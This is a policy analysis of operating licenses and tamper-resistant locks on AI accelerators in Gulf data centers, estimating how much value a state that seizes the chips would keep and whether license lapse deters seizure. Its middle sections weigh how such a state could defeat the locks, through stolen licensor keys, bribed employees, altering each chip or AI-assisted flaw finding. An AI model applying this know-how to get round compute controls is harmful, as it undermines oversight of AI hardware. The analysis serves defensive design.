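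These losses vary a great deal with the state's competence and plans. A capable state that ran jobs of moderate size might still get 80% or 90% of the work the owner would have got from the chips. A state that made poor repairs and tried to train a single huge model might get less than half.

### How long the chips keep their value

The value of the license also depends on how many useful years the chips have left. Cloud companies have kept GPUs in service for seven to nine years, and Zeoli notes that none of these GPUs were retired because they had stopped working. Google, for example, shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch. At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five or six years, then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

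Skeptics reply that a working chip can still be obsolete. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that AI hardware has a much shorter economic life than the five or six years over which big cloud companies depreciate it. Princeton CITP argues that three-year-old chips lose their economic purpose once competitors install much faster ones.

Rents in 2026 have contradicted that prediction. An H100 now rents for more than it did several years ago because demand has outrun chip production, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Some customers also choose the H100 because it can give the best value for money on training jobs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Jeong's Korean article *AI Chip Shortage Makes Even Nvidia's Old H100 Scarce* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. That was about half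 the rent of Nvidia's newer B200.

The exact rental price of an H100 is uncertain. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, against $2.74 in actual deals. But even the A100, which dates from 2020, is still in demand. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

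Purchase prices are less encouraging. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which collected eBay listings, found that by March 2026 a second-hand A100 cost $1,900, or 84% less than at its release in 2020, an average fall of about 2.6% a month. The V100, two years older, had lost 99% and cost $60. Banks and investors also value Nvidia's chips at less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Rents and prices can diverge because a rent reflects the present shortage, whereas a buyer also considers what the chip will earn after the shortage ends.

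### The retained share

The retained share is the value that the seizing state gets from the chips under the license, divided by the value that the same state would get from them without it. This ratio excludes losses that would happen even without the license. If the owner could have got 100 units of work from a fleet, and a seizing state short of parts and engineers could get 60 without the license, a retained share of 4% would leave the state with 2.4 units. The license would remove 57.6 units, and the other 40 would be lost anyway.

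As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a fleet has 48 months of useful life left and each month's work is worth 3% less than the previous month's. If the first month's work counts as one unit, the total is 1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97⁴⁷, or 25.6 units. A state that seizes the fleet with one month of license remaining gets 1 unit, or 4% of the total. With three months remaining it gets 2.9 units, or 11%, and with twelve months it gets 10.2 units, or 40%. In general, a state that seizes the fleet with L months remaining gets a share of (1 − 0.97^L) / (1 − 0.97^48).

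If the state's engineers unlock half the fleet after a year, perhaps by tampering with the chips or stealing the licensor's keys, that half would yield 7.7 units, because the last 36 months of the whole fleet's life are worth 15.4. In the one-month case, this would raise the state's total from 1 unit to 8.7 and the retained share from 4% to 34%.

The result also depends on how fast the chips lose value:

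| Monthly fall in value | One month left | Three months left | Twelve months left | One month left, half the fleet unlocked after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| 3% | 4% | 11% | 40% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 50% | 30% |

If rents hold steady, as they roughly have in 2026, the 0% row fits best. A short license then works better as long as the lock holds, because the first month is a smaller part of the chips' remaining value. But a state that unlocks the chips late also gains more, because they are still worth a lot. The 5% row better fits a state that cannot repair its servers, because breakdowns add to the ordinary fall in value.

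The time a state needs to unlock seized chips can matter as much as the length of the license, and often matters more. If the value of using the chips falls 3% a month and the state can't unlock any, shortening the license from a month to a week lowers the share of the fleet's value that the state keeps from 4% to 1%. With one-month licenses, a state that can unlock half the fleet keeps 43% if unlocking takes six months, 34% if it takes one year, 20% if it takes two and 11% if it takes three. The number of chips matters too, so a state that can unlock only a tenth of the fleet after a year keeps 10%. Very short licenses for a weak lock would inconvenience the licensor's customers for little gain.

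### Stockpiled licenses and rationing

The calculation assumes that the licensor knows how much licensed time remains. An owner who has saved unused licenses may have more time left than the licensor thinks, and a seizing state would get those licenses too. Three spare one-month licenses would raise the retained share in the example from 4% to 15%.

The risk is greatest where the state's own company operates the chips, because it could stockpile unused licenses before the state openly seized them. For instance, the company might run the chips at half capacity while requesting renewals as if they were fully used. Petrie's remedy in the firmware design is to have each chip prove that it has used its old licenses. This would catch the stockpiling if the chips produced the proof themselves and the operator could not forge it.

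Petrie's later design, the silicon lock, leaves an operator few licenses to save on a disk. The operator could still build up a reserve of allowance inside the chip if the licensor signed requests too freely, so the licensor would need to limit how much allowance it grants to one chip in a given period.

A state could also make a license last longer by using the chips sparingly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two options for a license, which can cover either a fixed amount of computation or a fixed period of clock time. Under the first, a state could run some of the chips and leave the rest idle, which would keep a small service going for many months. It would get no more computation in total, but a government that wanted to keep one military system running might value a tenth of the cluster for ten months more than all of it for one. The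 second option prevents this, but it requires a clock that the state cannot stop or turn back.

The state would presumably choose the date of the seizure. If every license renewed on the first of the month, the state would get the most use from the chips by seizing them on the second. A licensor could avoid this by renewing about a thirtieth of the licenses each day. On any date, the average chip would then have half a month of license left, and the chips would stop running gradually. Only half would still be running after 15 days, which would be very disruptive for a training job that needed all of them.

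### What happens when the power goes off

Under both of Petrie's locks, a chip that loses power loses its current allowance. With the firmware lock, the seizing state could then start any unused license still stored in the chip, but with the silicon lock it would need new licenses.

A state that unplugged the chips to move them would therefore end their use early. To avoid this, it would have to run them in place, in a building whose location everyone knew. This constraint matters more to an invader, which might want to ship the hardware home, than to a host state, which already has the power plant and cooling on site.

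The owner's staff could use the same rule. If they shut the cluster down before losing control of it, or if the operator did so from abroad before anyone cut the cables, the silicon lock would reduce the retained share to nearly zero. Under the firmware lock, a shutdown would destroy only the current license. Under either lock, a state that planned ahead would try to capture the control room first, while the machines were still running.

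A seizing state might have to restart the servers, because they would still have the owner's passwords and software, and the usual way to take over a computer without its password is to reboot it from another disk. Depending on the server, rebooting could also reset the accelerators, which would then lose their allowances.

A server that went through a full power cycle would need a new license to run again, so another state could end the seizing state's use of the chips, without destroying them, by cutting their electricity supply. Batteries and generators would delay the effect, and the attacker would have to be willing to strike infrastructure on the seizing state's territory. Everyday faults would also disable some servers, but only those that needed a full power cycle. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would affect at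 most 7% of a fleet in a month.

This rule makes recovering from a blackout harder for honest owners. An entire cluster would need fresh licenses at the same time, possibly with damaged communications. An owner in the Gulf, where Iranian strikes have already interrupted power to data centers, would want a reliable way to get licenses quickly.

### A fallback to 1% of performance

A chip does not have to stop completely when its license lapses. According to Ansari, RAND researchers described a scheme in 2024 in which GPUs drop to 1% of their computational performance. The owner could still run basic checks while waiting for a renewal.

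The fallback would help a seizing state only slightly. In the example, 1% of the remaining 24.6 units is about a quarter of a unit, which raises the share the state retains in the one-month case from 4% to 5%. The state would also have to power and cool the whole fleet to get this small amount of work.

But a hundred thousand chips at 1% can do as much arithmetic as a thousand unrestricted ones, which is enough for a modest AI service. The designers would also have to decide what the 1% refers to. CNAS explains that how fast a chip runs a trained model depends heavily on how fast it moves data through its memory. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused during that work, so a limit on arithmetic alone would slow the model by less than 99%. To ensure the full slowdown, the fallback would have to restrict memory traffic too.

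### What keeps its value regardless

An operating license applies only to the accelerators. The buildings, power plant and cooling system would still work after the license expired, and they last much longer than chips. The operators of the Jean Zay supercomputer expect their cooling system to last about 20 years and their electrical equipment 25. A state that could buy accelerators elsewhere might install them in the seized site and avoid years of construction.

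Racks such as Nvidia's NVL72, however, account for most of the cost of building a data center, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, costs about $3 million and takes up less than a square meter of floor. If, for illustration, racks made up two-thirds of a site's value and a one-month license left the state with 4% of the racks' value, the state would still hold about 36% of the site's value. Nearly all of this would be infrastructure, which is worth much less to a state that has no other accelerators to put in it.

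Gulf states would often gain no new infrastructure by seizing AI chips. For example, G42 reportedly owns the Stargate UAE site, so the Emirates would gain no new buildings or power supply by evicting the American operator.

The ordinary processors, network switches and storage drives inside the servers would also keep working without a license, so they would still have value. Memory has become particularly valuable. According to CNAS, some prices for DRAM, the working memory of most computers, rose more than 600% in 2025, and prices for the flash memory in storage drives rose more than 300%. A state could resell the removable modules or use them in other machines. The fastest memory would be harder to salvage because manufacturers package it together with the accelerator.

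The state could use locked accelerators for spare parts. If it had unlocked half the fleet, it could strip the other half for boards, fans and power supplies, and so lose less to ordinary breakdowns.

### What a few weeks of a very large cluster could achieve

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes periodic authorization for chips, says this would reduce the "long-term usability" of stolen hardware. But a state that seizes a cluster with a month left on its license can still use the entire cluster for that month.

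Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a leading model of 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The model card, a fact sheet that Meta published with the model, gives a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 1.29 million GPU-days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same work in about 13 days at the same efficiency. If failures left only 44% of its time useful, it would need about four weeks, just under a month. Petrie's sample licenses last six to eight days, so a captor with such a cluster would not finish in either case.

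Anyone can download Llama 3 405B, so a state would have no reason to repeat that run. It could instead use the same amount of computing to improve a newer open-weight model for its own purposes, such as finding flaws in foreign software. If it had captured an unencrypted copy of the owner's unfinished model, it could try to complete the training. A state that improvised the seizure, without its data, code and staff ready on the first day, would waste much of the license period.

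The state could train a model before the license expired, copy the weights to other chips, and keep using them after the seized cluster had stopped. The retained share doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if a month of work were worth about the same whatever the state does with it. Keeping 4% would be little gain for a state that wanted a data center for the next four years, but the first month might provide almost everything a state wanted if its aim was to complete one decisive project. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a race to superintelligence is closer to the second case.

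In ordinary times, the month is worth no more than it would cost to rent the same computing power. At October's transaction rate of $2.74 an hour, a month on 100,000 H100s would cost about $200 million. A government that could rent that much computing power would be foolish to wreck its alliance with Washington to get it by seizure. This comparison doesn't hold if nobody will rent to that government, or if the chip shortage means no cluster of that size is available at any price.

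Larger clusters need shorter licenses. The Emirates may eventually import 500,000 top Nvidia chips in a single year. If these were H100s and worked together as efficiently as Meta's did, they could complete a training run of Llama 3's size in about two and a half days. Meta's failure data suggest that they would be less efficient, at least under a new operator. But even at half Meta's efficiency, the run would take about five days, which is still within a one-week license.

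## Whether the lock would hold against a state that has the chips

A state that seizes the chips can attack an operating license under better conditions than any other opponent. It has the chips in its own buildings, and so many of them that its engineers can ruin hundreds in experiments. It can hire specialists openly and keep its laboratories working for as long as the chips are worth having. Even if it unlocks only half the fleet after a year, it keeps about a third of the fleet's value.

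### Why detecting tampering is no help

Much of the research on controlling AI chips concerns treaties in which states agree to limits and check each other's compliance. A security measure is useful in that setting if it exposes cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes verification as typically working by detecting violations. Ansari likewise argues that a state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find later. Exposing cheating does not help after a seizure, because there is nothing left to detect.

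Other defenses work only while somebody friendly controls the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include firmware-based offline licensing. The last resort in its own scheme is to cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, but a state that had seized the facility would control the power. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the American research institute MIRI, estimates that a mix of cheap enclosures, sensors and unannounced inspections could secure a cluster against covert communication for under 1% of the cluster's cost, but that estimate is for guarded facilities. Even RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which aims to protect AI models against the most advanced states, relies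 on purpose-built sites with restricted physical access.

After a seizure, a chip's only protection is the tamper resistance that engineers built into it or its casing. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), manufacturers must design tamper protection and similar features into the silicon before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. An owner can't add them to chips already on site when relations with the host state worsen.

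### The attackers that designers had in mind

Petrie designed the silicon lock mainly to stop a covert $1 billion private project from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. For the "ambitious" case, in which a state attacks openly, Petrie accepts that the state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, may know of secret weaknesses in common cryptography, and may already have the tools and experience for sophisticated physical attacks.

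Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in the license check, which existing techniques can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware itself, though only selectively. States with semiconductor laboratories could take chips apart, work out their design and alter their circuits. Ansari wants locks to make evasion more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, but asks only that attacks by states be detectable. A lock could therefore meet Ansari's standard and still fail to protect a cluster seized by a state.

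Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip and checks or limits what the chip does. They require it to resist tampering even by states, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a very high standard of physical protection could take several years to develop.

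The companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers a state that openly breaks a treaty. Such a state might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, then exploit it across all its accelerators. A state that seized chips could do the same. A Gulf government could certainly afford the effort, but it would probably lack the laboratories and experienced staff at first.

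### Attacks repeated on every chip

Some attacks, such as physically altering a chip's circuits, must be repeated on every chip. Ansari argues that these attacks "do not scale", because altering thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state.

Whether that is right depends on how long each chip takes to alter. Suppose, for illustration, that one workstation can alter one chip a day. A laboratory with 100 workstations would finish 5,000 chips in 50 days, but 500,000 chips would take about 14 years, by which time most of them would be worthless. With 1,000 workstations, those 500,000 chips would take about 16 months.

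The cost at that speed would not stop a rich government. If each workstation and its staff cost $3 million a year, unlocking a chip would cost about $8,200. A new GPU costs about $42,000 in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. Unlocking would cost more than buying only if each chip took more than five days, and a state under embargo might pay more than the market price.

The time needed to unlock the chips would reduce the state's gain more than the cost would. The earlier example assumed one-month licenses and chips that lose 3% of their value a month. Suppose the state's engineers also need a year of research before they can alter the first chip. If they then used 100 workstations on 500,000 chips, the state would keep 9% of the fleet's value, compared with 4% if it unlocked nothing. With 1,000 workstations, it would keep 45%.

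One chip a day is too fast a pace for Petrie's silicon lock, because an attacker would have to defeat most of its thousands of security blocks. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and the attacker needed to alter 5,000, finishing in a day would leave 17 seconds per alteration. If each alteration took ten minutes, a chip would take 35 days and cost about $285,000 at the same rates. If each alteration also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip, fewer than 1% of the chips would survive.

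Ansari's claim is therefore convincing for a lock with thousands of separate parts, if an attacker has to defeat every one. It is much weaker for a lock with a single point of failure, where a technician might need only an hour per chip once researchers had worked out the attack. A thousand technicians working eight-hour days would then get through 500,000 chips in about two months. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious than Ansari. They think whether an attack scales depends on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money needed per chip.

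### Attacks that work once for every chip

Other attacks need to succeed only once. For example, a state that stole the licensor's private key could sign valid licenses for all the chips that accept that key. The chips don't contain the key, so the state would have to break into the licensor's systems, or bribe or coerce someone who works there.

Petrie recommends storing keys in specialized hardware and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. The second measure can help a great deal. If each of three parties had a 10% chance of having its key stolen, and any two keys were enough to sign a license, a thief would have about a 3% chance of getting enough keys. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if the parties shared software or a supplier.

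Petrie also proposes different keys for different batches of chips. If a campus of 500,000 chips used 50 keys, one stolen key would unlock only 10,000 chips. Using separate keys would add little protection if the licensor stored all 50 in the same vault.

A licensor that discovered the theft of its private key after a seizure could do almost nothing about it. In the silicon lock, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. In Petrie's firmware lock, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new key, but the state would not install it.

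Flaws in the lock's design raise the same problem. A manufacturer normally fixes a firmware flaw once it is discovered, then prevents chips from going back to the old version. As Petrie points out, a flaw in one signed release could be exploited indefinitely on chips last updated before or with that release. Seized chips would stay at the version they had when they were seized, while the state's engineers could keep looking for flaws for years.

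Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. A hidden weakness inserted during design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. A Gulf host would have few opportunities for such sabotage because it doesn't make the chips, but an invader that captured a chip factory might have more.

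A state could prepare any of these attacks before the seizure by buying a few locked chips of the same model and having its engineers study them for years. It might then unlock the seized chips almost immediately and keep nearly all of their value. If it began only after the seizure and succeeded a year later, it would keep 64% of their value under the same assumptions as before.

### How the size of the campus changes the incentive

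A one-time attack costs about the same however many chips it unlocks. If the research for it cost $1 billion, a state with 500,000 chips would pay $2,000 per chip, about one month's rent for an H100 at October's transaction rate. A state with 10,000 chips would pay $100,000 per chip, more than twice the price of a new one.

| Chips seized | Cost per chip of a $1 billion one-time attack | Time to alter each chip separately, 100 workstations | Same, 1,000 workstations |
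|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 35,000 | $29,000 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | 14 years | 16 months |
| 2.5 million | $400 | 68 years | 7 years |

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, the number in the second row. The 2.5 million figure is Just Security's estimate for the finished Emirati campus. Once a state had seized about 24,000 chips, a $1 billion attack on the lock would cost less than replacing them, and each company's first approval already exceeded that number.

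Larger campuses therefore make a one-time attack more attractive and a chip-by-chip attack less useful, unless the state adds workstations in proportion. For the campuses now planned in the Gulf, a licensor should worry more about its keys and the quality of its design than about how hard it is to alter a single chip. Splitting the chips among smaller sites would not help much, because the same host state could seize them all. Using several different locks would help, because the state would have to research each one separately.

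The reward for breaking the lock may also be larger than the size of one campus suggests. A flaw that unlocks chips in Abu Dhabi would also unlock smuggled chips of the same design anywhere in the world, and other buyers would pay for it.

### Firmware locks, distributed circuits and sealed enclosures

The firmware lock is the weakest of the three against a state that has seized the chips. It relies on the chip's check for signed firmware, which Petrie and Aarne warn is not completely resistant to physical attack. It is also open to more kinds of one-time failure. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's firmware-signing key as well as the licensor's key, or persuade an employee to create modified firmware. A capable state would probably unlock most of a fleet protected this way within a year or two, possibly much sooner.

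Distributed circuits do best against chip-by-chip attacks. They also remove some of the weaknesses that an attacker would need to break only once, because the blocks are fixed in silicon and don't depend on the manufacturer's firmware key. To address the remaining ones, Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block in each chip, with different cryptography and in some cases none, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't unlock everything. A route through the chip that avoids all the blocks would still defeat the design, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every path passes through several of them.

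Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also has to resist subtler attacks, such as reading secrets from its power use. This objection looks manageable, because even if each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 2% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%.

A tamper-responding enclosure is a sealed case with sensors in its walls and a battery that powers them when the main power is off. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the chip's secrets or permanently disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne distinguish it from a tamper-evident enclosure, which only shows that someone has opened it and would be useless after a seizure. To disable the chip, they favor mechanisms such as tiny one-time switches throughout the circuitry, which designers would have to include from the start, or components added outside the chip that destroy it with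 excess voltage.

The enclosure discourages trial and error because the state loses a chip with each failed attempt. But Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. They also describe an enclosure that erases data the chip needs to run. If those data were the same for every chip, one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak them, and the state could restore the whole fleet.

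The size of the enclosure matters a great deal. A case around each chip must be closely integrated with the chip and its cooling. A case around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but one break-in would expose every GPU inside. With 72 GPUs to a rack, a campus of 500,000 has about 7,000 racks. A laboratory that could open 100 cases a day would need about 14 years to reach every GPU if each case held one, and about ten weeks if each held a rack.

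The best protection would combine circuits distributed across thousands of blocks with an enclosure around each chip, so that an attacker would have to get through the enclosure before starting on the circuits. But an enclosure would not help if the attacker stole the license key, because the chips would accept licenses forged with it.

### What engineers have built and tested

According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale as of April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Strong enclosures are therefore commercially possible, but an AI accelerator is harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry away.

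Enclosures for accelerators are at an earlier stage. An undated recruitment post by jonathan h describes TamperSec, a startup that develops secure enclosures for AI hardware and was hiring engineers to design and prototype them. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), researchers presented experiments in which they irreversibly damaged GPUs as a response to tampering. The experiments show that destroying the chip is feasible, but an enclosure must also detect a skilled intruder in time and avoid destroying customers' chips by mistake. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a campus of 500,000 GPUs would lose 500 a year, worth about $21 million.

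More recent work still treats this kind of protection as yet to be developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among proposed solutions. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed, and a tamper-resistant hardware module to protect model weights ranked eighth in importance.

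Nvidia has made more progress with confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and lets the customer check that nobody has altered the system running it. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia and AMD are building this protection for companies that run sensitive work on shared machines. But Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's existing security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. A cloud customer needs protection from other users of the machine and perhaps from the cloud company, and neither is likely to attack the chips physically.

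Nobody appears to have published a test in which a well-equipped team tried to unlock accelerators protected by any of the three locks. The estimates here therefore rest on paper designs and on experience with much smaller devices.

### Help from a larger chip power

A Gulf state without its own laboratories might ask a major chipmaking country for help. China is the obvious candidate, since it has a large chip industry and firms that already repair embargoed Nvidia hardware. There is no known case of such help. But Petrie's description of a state attacker, with experience of chip design and perhaps secret knowledge of cryptography, fits a major chipmaking country much better than the Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

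China could gain a lot by helping to unlock the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. A seized campus of 500,000 chips would equal almost half of China's total. In exchange for unlocking them, China might ask for a share of the chips or their computing power. If China took half, the seizing state would gain half as much, and it would depend on Beijing just as it lost access to American suppliers.

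The helper would also have a reason not to help. If it already knew of a flaw, it could use it quietly on smuggled chips. Publicly unlocking a well-known campus would alert the manufacturer, which would then fix the flaw in its next generation of chips. A government might accept losing the use of the flaw in future chips to unlock half a million, but probably not to unlock a few thousand.

For these reasons, help matters most to the largest campuses. It would aid one-time attacks more than physical ones, because the helper could study a few sample chips in its own laboratories and send back the results. Altering 500,000 chips separately would still take a great many workstations, wherever they were.

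### AI tools that find flaws

Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in the protected areas of small embedded processors. People had previously found those flaws only by manual analysis. Current AI models can search much larger bodies of code, and Gekker and colleagues warn that AI's growing abilities help attackers find vulnerabilities. They also recommend using AI to write more secure code and audit systems at scale, so the same progress also helps the lock's designers.

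Before a seizure, the manufacturer and the state are roughly even, because the manufacturer can use the same AI models to search the firmware for flaws and fix what it finds. After a seizure, only the state benefits as the models improve every few months, because the firmware on the seized chips no longer changes. If the cluster's licenses still had a few weeks to run, the state could even use the captured chips to search for flaws.

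This should considerably lower confidence in the firmware lock. A state with good AI tools might need only months to break it, when a reasonable guess would otherwise be a year or two. The licensor's computers also run software, so better tools increase the risk of key theft for all three locks.

The silicon lock should be less vulnerable to flaws in its own logic, because the part of each block that checks signatures is small enough that engineers could plausibly prove it correct mathematically before manufacture. AI tools would do little to speed up the thousands of physical alterations needed on every chip. A well-audited silicon lock with separately held keys would probably keep most of a large fleet locked for the rest of the chips' useful life if a Gulf state were acting alone. Against a major chip power, or a state helped by one, the chance of that looks closer to even.

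## Whether the prospect of lapse would deter seizure

Even if the chips in a seized cluster stop working when their license lapses, the owner does not get the cluster back. An operating license is therefore worthwhile to the owner mainly if the prospect of lapse deters the government from seizing it.

### Denial and punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack, in a 1959 monograph and later in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterward, while deterrence by denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will not achieve its aim. Snyder was writing about the Cold War, when the United States threatened to punish a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons and NATO kept ground forces there to deny the Soviets the territory.

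Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial in a table based on Snyder's monograph. Punishment does more damage than denial, but the defender is less likely to carry it out, and the attacker finds the damage harder to estimate.

An operating license denies a seizing state the use of the chips without anyone having to decide to retaliate, because the licensor only has to leave renewal requests unanswered. To punish a Gulf ally, an American president would have to freeze its investments or withdraw military support, and either would hurt American interests too. Other ways of denying a captor the use of a cluster also require a decision. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating actions against a rival's AI project, from espionage through cyberattacks to missile strikes on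 data centers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, draw a similar contrast for AI treaties. Checking whether a state complies is effective only if the state fears punishment for refusing, whereas rules built into the chips keep working even when the authorities cannot reach the chips.

Snyder did not think anyone could completely separate punishment from denial. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, for example, the lapse of their licenses would punish the Emirates as well as deny them the use of the chips.

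### The condition for seizure

A government that weighs only its gains and losses will seize the chips if

rV + B > C

V is the value of using the chips, after the losses any seizing state would suffer from missing parts, engineers and support. The share of V that the state retains is r, which is 1 if the chips need no license. B is what the state gains even if the chips don't work, such as leverage in a dispute. C is what the state loses through retaliation and lost supply, including any rent or computing power it was already getting lawfully from the site.

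Suppose V is 100 and the license lowers r from 1 to 0.34, the result for one-month licenses if the state's engineers unlock half the fleet after a year.

| B | C | Total gain without a license | Total gain with a license | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 110 | 44 | The license prevents the seizure |
| 50 | 60 | 150 | 84 | The state seizes the chips anyway |
| 10 | 120 | 110 | 44 | The state would not have seized them in either case |

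The license changes the decision only if C minus B lies between rV and V, here between 34 and 100. A stronger lock widens this range. If the state expected to unlock nothing, r would be 0.04 and the range would start at 4. The state with B = 50 would then gain 54 at a cost of 60, so it would leave the chips alone. If the state expected to unlock the whole fleet after a year, r would be 0.64, and even the state in the first row would seize the chips. No lock can deter a state for which B alone exceeds C.

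### Which real situations fall in the band

The Gulf today looks most like the third row. At October's transaction rate, a month's use of 100,000 H100s is worth about $200 million. Over 48 months, with the value falling 3% a month, the total is about $5 billion, and a capable state that seized the chips might get $4 billion of that. If Washington's response cost the Emirates only 1% of their $1 trillion of American investments, they would lose $10 billion, not counting lost chip deliveries or military protection. They would have no reason to seize such a cluster even if it had no lock.

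For 500,000 H100s, V would be about $20 billion, so a cost of $10 billion would no longer be enough to prevent a seizure by itself. A license that lowered r to 0.34 would cut the state's gain to $6.8 billion, which is less than that cost. The license could therefore prevent the seizure of a large campus even if a small one would be safe without it.

A host can also move into the band when C falls, as it would if the Emirates stopped expecting more American chips. A government at war might want the chips for intelligence or air defense and value them well above their market rent. It might also expect Washington to hesitate to punish an ally during the fighting.

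Seizure for leverage belongs in the second row because its benefit, B, does not depend on running the chips. An invader has usually already accepted the costs of war and sanctions, so taking the chips adds little to the cost, C, and retaining even a small share of B could make seizure worthwhile.

Secret orders to an operator do not fit the condition well, because C is low and r stays close to 1 unless the state thinks the licensor will find out.

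In Aschenbrenner's scenario of a race to superintelligence, V is very large. If V were 1,000 instead of 100, with B at 10 and C at 120, the license would have to push r below 0.11 to prevent the seizure. Even 0.11 would be too high if most of the value came in the first month. An operating license is therefore least reliable as a deterrent in the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most.

### Whether the state would know about the lock and believe in it

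Yamashita gives the usual conditions for deterrence: a defender needs the capability to act and the will to use it, and must make both known to the opponent. A secret lock would stop the state from using the chips but would not deter it from seizing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same point about sabotage between AI powers, arguing that each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge.

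The engineers at a Gulf data center would know about the licenses because they would have to load them. But the order to seize the site would come from a ruler or a security adviser, who might not know the licenses exist. The licensor could show senior officials what a lapse does by letting the licenses on a few racks expire in front of them, though this would lose some hours of work.

It is harder to convince the state that its own engineers would fail to break the lock. Deterrence depends on the state's estimate of r, which may be wrong. Suppose a state with B = 10 and C = 60 believes it will keep 80% of the chips' value, but the true figure is 4%. It seizes the chips because it expects to gain 90 and lose 60. It gains only 14, so it ends up worse off, and the owner has lost the cluster. A weak lock deters seizure as well as a strong one if the state believes it is strong.

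A government would have some reason for doubt. Aarne and Petrie warn that security features designed for commercial customers are often not secure enough for use between states, partly because chipmakers compromise on testing to release new products quickly. Among other safeguards, they propose giving outside researchers randomly selected devices to attack. Several years of failed attacks would be much better evidence than a manufacturer's assurances. But one published success would raise every government's estimate of r at once, and the vulnerable chips would already be in place.

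### Whether the refusal would last

Even if nobody can break the lock, the licensor can restore the chips' value by renewing the licenses. Suppose again that a month of license remains at the time of the seizure and that the value of use falls 3% a month. A state that gets renewals after six months keeps 82% of the fleet's value, compared with 64% after one year, 36% after two years, and 17% after three. Renewing after two years protects the chips no better than a lock that fails on half of them after one year.

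The state does not need to be confident that the licensor will give in. If it sees a 30% chance of renewal before the first license runs out and no chance afterward, its expected share is 33%.

Recent changes to American export restrictions give it some grounds for hope. In January 2026 the United States decided to consider H200 exports to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology interpreted as a sign that Washington was more willing to replace strict exclusion with managed access. In July the United States loosened controls on the Emirates. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connected the closer relationship between the two countries to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Just Security could find no new security commitments by the Emirates in return.

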